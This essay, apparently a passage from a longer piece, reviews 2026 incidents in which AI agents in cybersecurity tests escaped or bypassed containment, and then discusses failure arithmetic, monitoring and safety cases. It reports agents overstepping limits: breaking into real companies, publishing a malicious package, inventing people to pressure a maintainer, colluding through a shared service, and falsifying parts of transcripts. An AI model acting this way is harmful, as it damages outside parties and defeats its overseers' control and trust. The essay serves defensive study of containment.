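Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench, a public test of the first two conditions. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that frontier models often escaped containers with known weaknesses, and that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the public test. The test doesn't measure how well sound, patched configurations hold, because the researchers put a weakness in each of its 18 tasks. They also told the models to escape, and left escapes through the hypervisor out of scope. During development, models found four ways out that the researchers had not planted. This is perhaps more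 worrying for operators, because even specialists building a test of containment had left unintended ways out.

Three sets of incidents in 2026 are better evidence about ordinary weaknesses. All happened in cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a designated target with the filters that would normally block such work switched off. These conditions were harsher than an office assistant would face, but nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone outside the test.

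### A wrong setting

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which its models had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six such runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been asked to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated company's network. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

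The failure was a configuration error. The agents were looking for the hidden text, as instructed, and never tested the image or the host boundary. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

Each incident involved a different model. In four runs, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one with the same name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python package registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

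Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model stopped, but accepts that three unrelated incidents can't establish a trend. Even that model stopped only after the break-in. A closed connection would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models believed.

One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to gain further access, so the fourth condition failed there too. The registry's automatic checks later removed the package.

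The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breach. Yet this kind of fault is the easiest to find, because a tester can start a program inside the environment before a run begins and check whether it can reach an outside address.

### A connection left open on purpose

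AISI, unlike Anthropic, knew that its agents could use the internet. It had given them access so they could download tools and to make the test resemble a real attacker's situation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

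The agents were trying to solve the challenge AISI set. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine and none tried to break out, so the host boundary was again untested. AISI had chosen not to require the third condition, that connections be checked, but the fourth condition held.

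In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training might not need that instruction.

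Resetting the environment between runs would not have separated these agents, because a reset does not erase what an agent has posted on an outside website. One of them left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then raised an alert about an unusual data transfer, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI is now giving this kind of test the detailed egress filters its other tests already had, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

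### Agents that broke the boundary

Some of OpenAI's agents broke through boundaries that the company had expected to hold. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent worked in its own container and had no direct internet access. When an agent needed to install software, a package service inside OpenAI's network fetched the packages from outside for it.

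According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service from 8 July and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack independently. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the package service as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

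Both the boundary's code and the checks on its connections failed. On 9 July, two agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machine running their containers. One of them then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent got out through the package service. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from one of the package service's containers and take control of its host machine.

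From 9 July, one of the agents got the package service to store the agent's own image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute. A machine that had pinned the trusted image by digest should have rejected it.

OpenAI had set up the package service partly as a safeguard, so that containers would not contact public registries themselves. This should worry operators, because the safeguards described in earlier sections have the same structure. A credential proxy, service-gator and OpenShell's gateway are all programs that accept input from the agent and have access that the agent lacks. An agent that finds a flaw in one of them may not need to escape to the host.

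Starting agents in fresh containers did not fully reset OpenAI's environment either, because all the agents shared a package service. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in that service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Responders used clean images to reinstall the compromised machines they knew of, but they also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, begin rebuilding a whole cluster with its database and storage, and take the package service out of the environment.

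The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about learning how the automatic scorer worked. METR says that within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but didn't use it because they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going when they could already produce correct answers. However, its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

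Both reports describe agents that were trying to pass a partly broken test, not seeking freedom for its own sake. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

| Condition | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound boundary code | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |
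| Correct configuration | Failed | As intended | Weak, since agents shared one login to the package service |
| Checked connections | Failed because of the configuration | Absent by choice | Failed |
| Care with the agent's output | Failed at one security company | Held | Failed at Hugging Face, whose servers processed hostile data |

A stronger boundary between agent and host would have changed nothing in the first two columns. In the third column, it might have stopped agents from escaping to the host, but not from misusing the package service, which they could reach from inside their containers.

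### The arithmetic of scale

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, according to METR. At that scale even a very reliable boundary is likely to fail somewhere. If each run has a probability p of a failure, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.001, so 999 runs in 1,000 go well. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

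| Number of runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

To keep the chance of any failure over 1,000 runs down to 1 per cent, the operator would need a boundary that fails no more than about once in 100,000 runs. A thousand independent runs without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 such runs.

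### One flaw on every machine

Runs that start from the same image share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case, one image in 1,000 has a fatal flaw and every agent started from that image finds it. An operator who starts 1,000 runs from a single image then has a 0.1 per cent chance of any failure, compared with 63 per cent if each run had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing. But if the image has the flaw, all 1,000 runs fail. The average number of failures is one in both cases. Although most organisations could deal with one escaped agent, very few could deal with 1,000 at once.

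Real cases lie between these extremes, since not every agent finds a given flaw. The 2026 incidents suggest that failures come in clusters. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company because of the same coincidence of names. At OpenAI, the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds.

Flaws shared by every copy of an image also make testing less informative. If a thousand runs from one image pass without incident, they have tested just one configuration, and they may show only that no agent had a reason to look for the flaw.

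The same uniformity makes repair easier, because one corrected image fixes every machine that starts from it. This helps only if the operator acts quickly. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public. A new image also doesn't change anything the agents have stored in persistent folders and shared services.

Operators can keep identical images and still avoid a single point of failure if the layers around the image differ, as Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2017. If two layers each fail independently in one run in 1,000, both fail together in one run in a million. The chance of a complete failure over 1,000 runs then falls from 63 per cent with one layer to 0.1 per cent with two. At OpenAI, one flaw in the package service defeated both the container and the outbound filter, which had looked like two independent layers. Agents could reach the service from inside the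 container, and the service could reach outside despite the filter.

### Is a stronger sandbox the first remedy?

After the Hugging Face attack, many people blamed OpenAI for not isolating its agents properly. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) calls the unsupervised chaos completely avoidable. OpenAI's first measures largely followed the critics' advice. The company required all work in the affected environment to run in a microVM, at first blocked every outbound connection, and later added two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models without live internet access.

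This remedy is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. AISI holds that good containment shouldn't rely on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. But the remedy can disrupt research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, with many workloads still paused in August while their environments awaited upgrades.

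The first round of hardening did not close every gap. In September one of OpenAI's agents got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

To show that isolation is enough, its supporters would need published results from determined attacks on it, repeated for each stronger model. The results should include the number of attempts, the computing power used and the number of successes. OpenAI has begun such work by setting its strongest models to attack its new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents' findings included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across isolated tasks.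 It is much better for OpenAI to learn this from its own tests than from another company's breach. But these findings also mean that even a virtual machine, the strongest boundary compared earlier, can't be the only one for models of this ability.

### What training adds

In late September, an OpenAI developer replied to the critics on X. In the reply, as quoted by Kingscote, the developer agreed that sandboxing is important, especially during training and evaluation, but argued that people have to understand reinforcement learning to see why the problem is harder than "just put it in a sandbox". In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks in an environment and reward successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success.

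OpenAI's report supports the developer's point. In May, agents had begun to communicate through the package service and had used it to reach the internet. The research model behind most of the July attack trained during that period. OpenAI also found training tasks on which a model had earned a reward by going beyond its intended tools. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. A small leak in a sandbox can therefore do more damage in training than in ordinary use, because it can teach the model to look for leaks.

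CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as much as of security. It also describes a later experiment in which OpenAI gave its models the harness and instructions from its commercial products. Their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym then fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In the illustration above, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of a failure in 1,000 runs from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

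OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them on the same test that had gone wrong. The case would be much stronger if outside researchers found a similar reduction on unfamiliar tasks, including impossible ones, where the agent could escape. Even then, better instructions would help less with models still in training. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage because it is less certain of the models' alignment.

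For most operators, the dispute is less important than it looks because they have no say in how a model is trained. With little effort, they can choose a harness, write clear limits into the instructions and avoid assigning impossible tasks, but they still have the most control over isolation.

### Several layers, with someone watching

Kingscote thinks a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's own machine, but that cybersecurity tests need a system of defences. He prefers to run gVisor inside Kubernetes, with tools that filter network traffic and watch activity in the host's kernel, and monitoring at every level. The hard part is then reading millions of early signals quickly enough to act on them. This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements, but it fits the July incident, in which individual controls worked and agents went round them.

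Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover the agents' message board and to find that the agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The responders repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents were using another flaw in the same service.

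OpenAI has since changed the default. Help Net Security describes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't rule that out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

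OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but the people who made this estimate already knew what to look for. The records that monitors use may also be unreliable. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made parts of the record show a different command from the one that ran, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but an outsider can't tell.

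To judge a monitored system, an operator needs to know what share of deliberately planted violations the monitors catch and how many false alarms they raise. The operator also has to be able to stop an agent before it can do harm. AISI's staff ended the runs an hour after the alert, which is fast, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for about three days.

### Safety cases for containment

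Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI treats as a goal it has not yet reached.

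In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the proposal, letting it continue would have required a safety case, meaning a positive argument that doing so was safe.

If the central claim is that no agent in a training run can affect anything outside its environment, the four conditions become parts of that claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | A finding that would defeat it |
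|---|---|---|
| The boundary's code is sound | The strongest available models attacked it at length and failed | An escape that nobody has explained and fixed |
| The configuration is correct | A probe inside each environment, run just before training, reached nothing outside | A machine whose digest differs from that of the tested image |
| Every connection is checked | A complete list of the services that agents can reach, each tested as if an agent already controlled it | A service missing from the list |
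| Recipients take care | Reviewers and automatic checks caught harmful outputs planted as a test | A planted output that reached a real system |

A case of this kind would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, because the probe in the second row is quick and hard to misread. It might also have led OpenAI to treat the package service as part of the boundary. It could not have found the unknown flaws in that service, but the third row would have required someone to ask what would happen if the service had such a flaw.

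OpenAI concedes that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The first row of the table shows this problem most clearly, since the boundary has to hold the next model but the strongest attacker available to test it is normally the previous one. Mowshowitz doubts the proposal would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a vast improvement on present practice.

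A developer that writes its own safety case also has an interest in accepting it. OpenAI's November account mentions review by its internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR has documented 44 instances of misbehaviour by the agents of leading AI companies, including escapes from test environments and falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The same access would let outsiders check a safety case before a training run begins. The best evidence that safety cases work would be a developer holding back a run because an outside reviewer had rejected its safety case.
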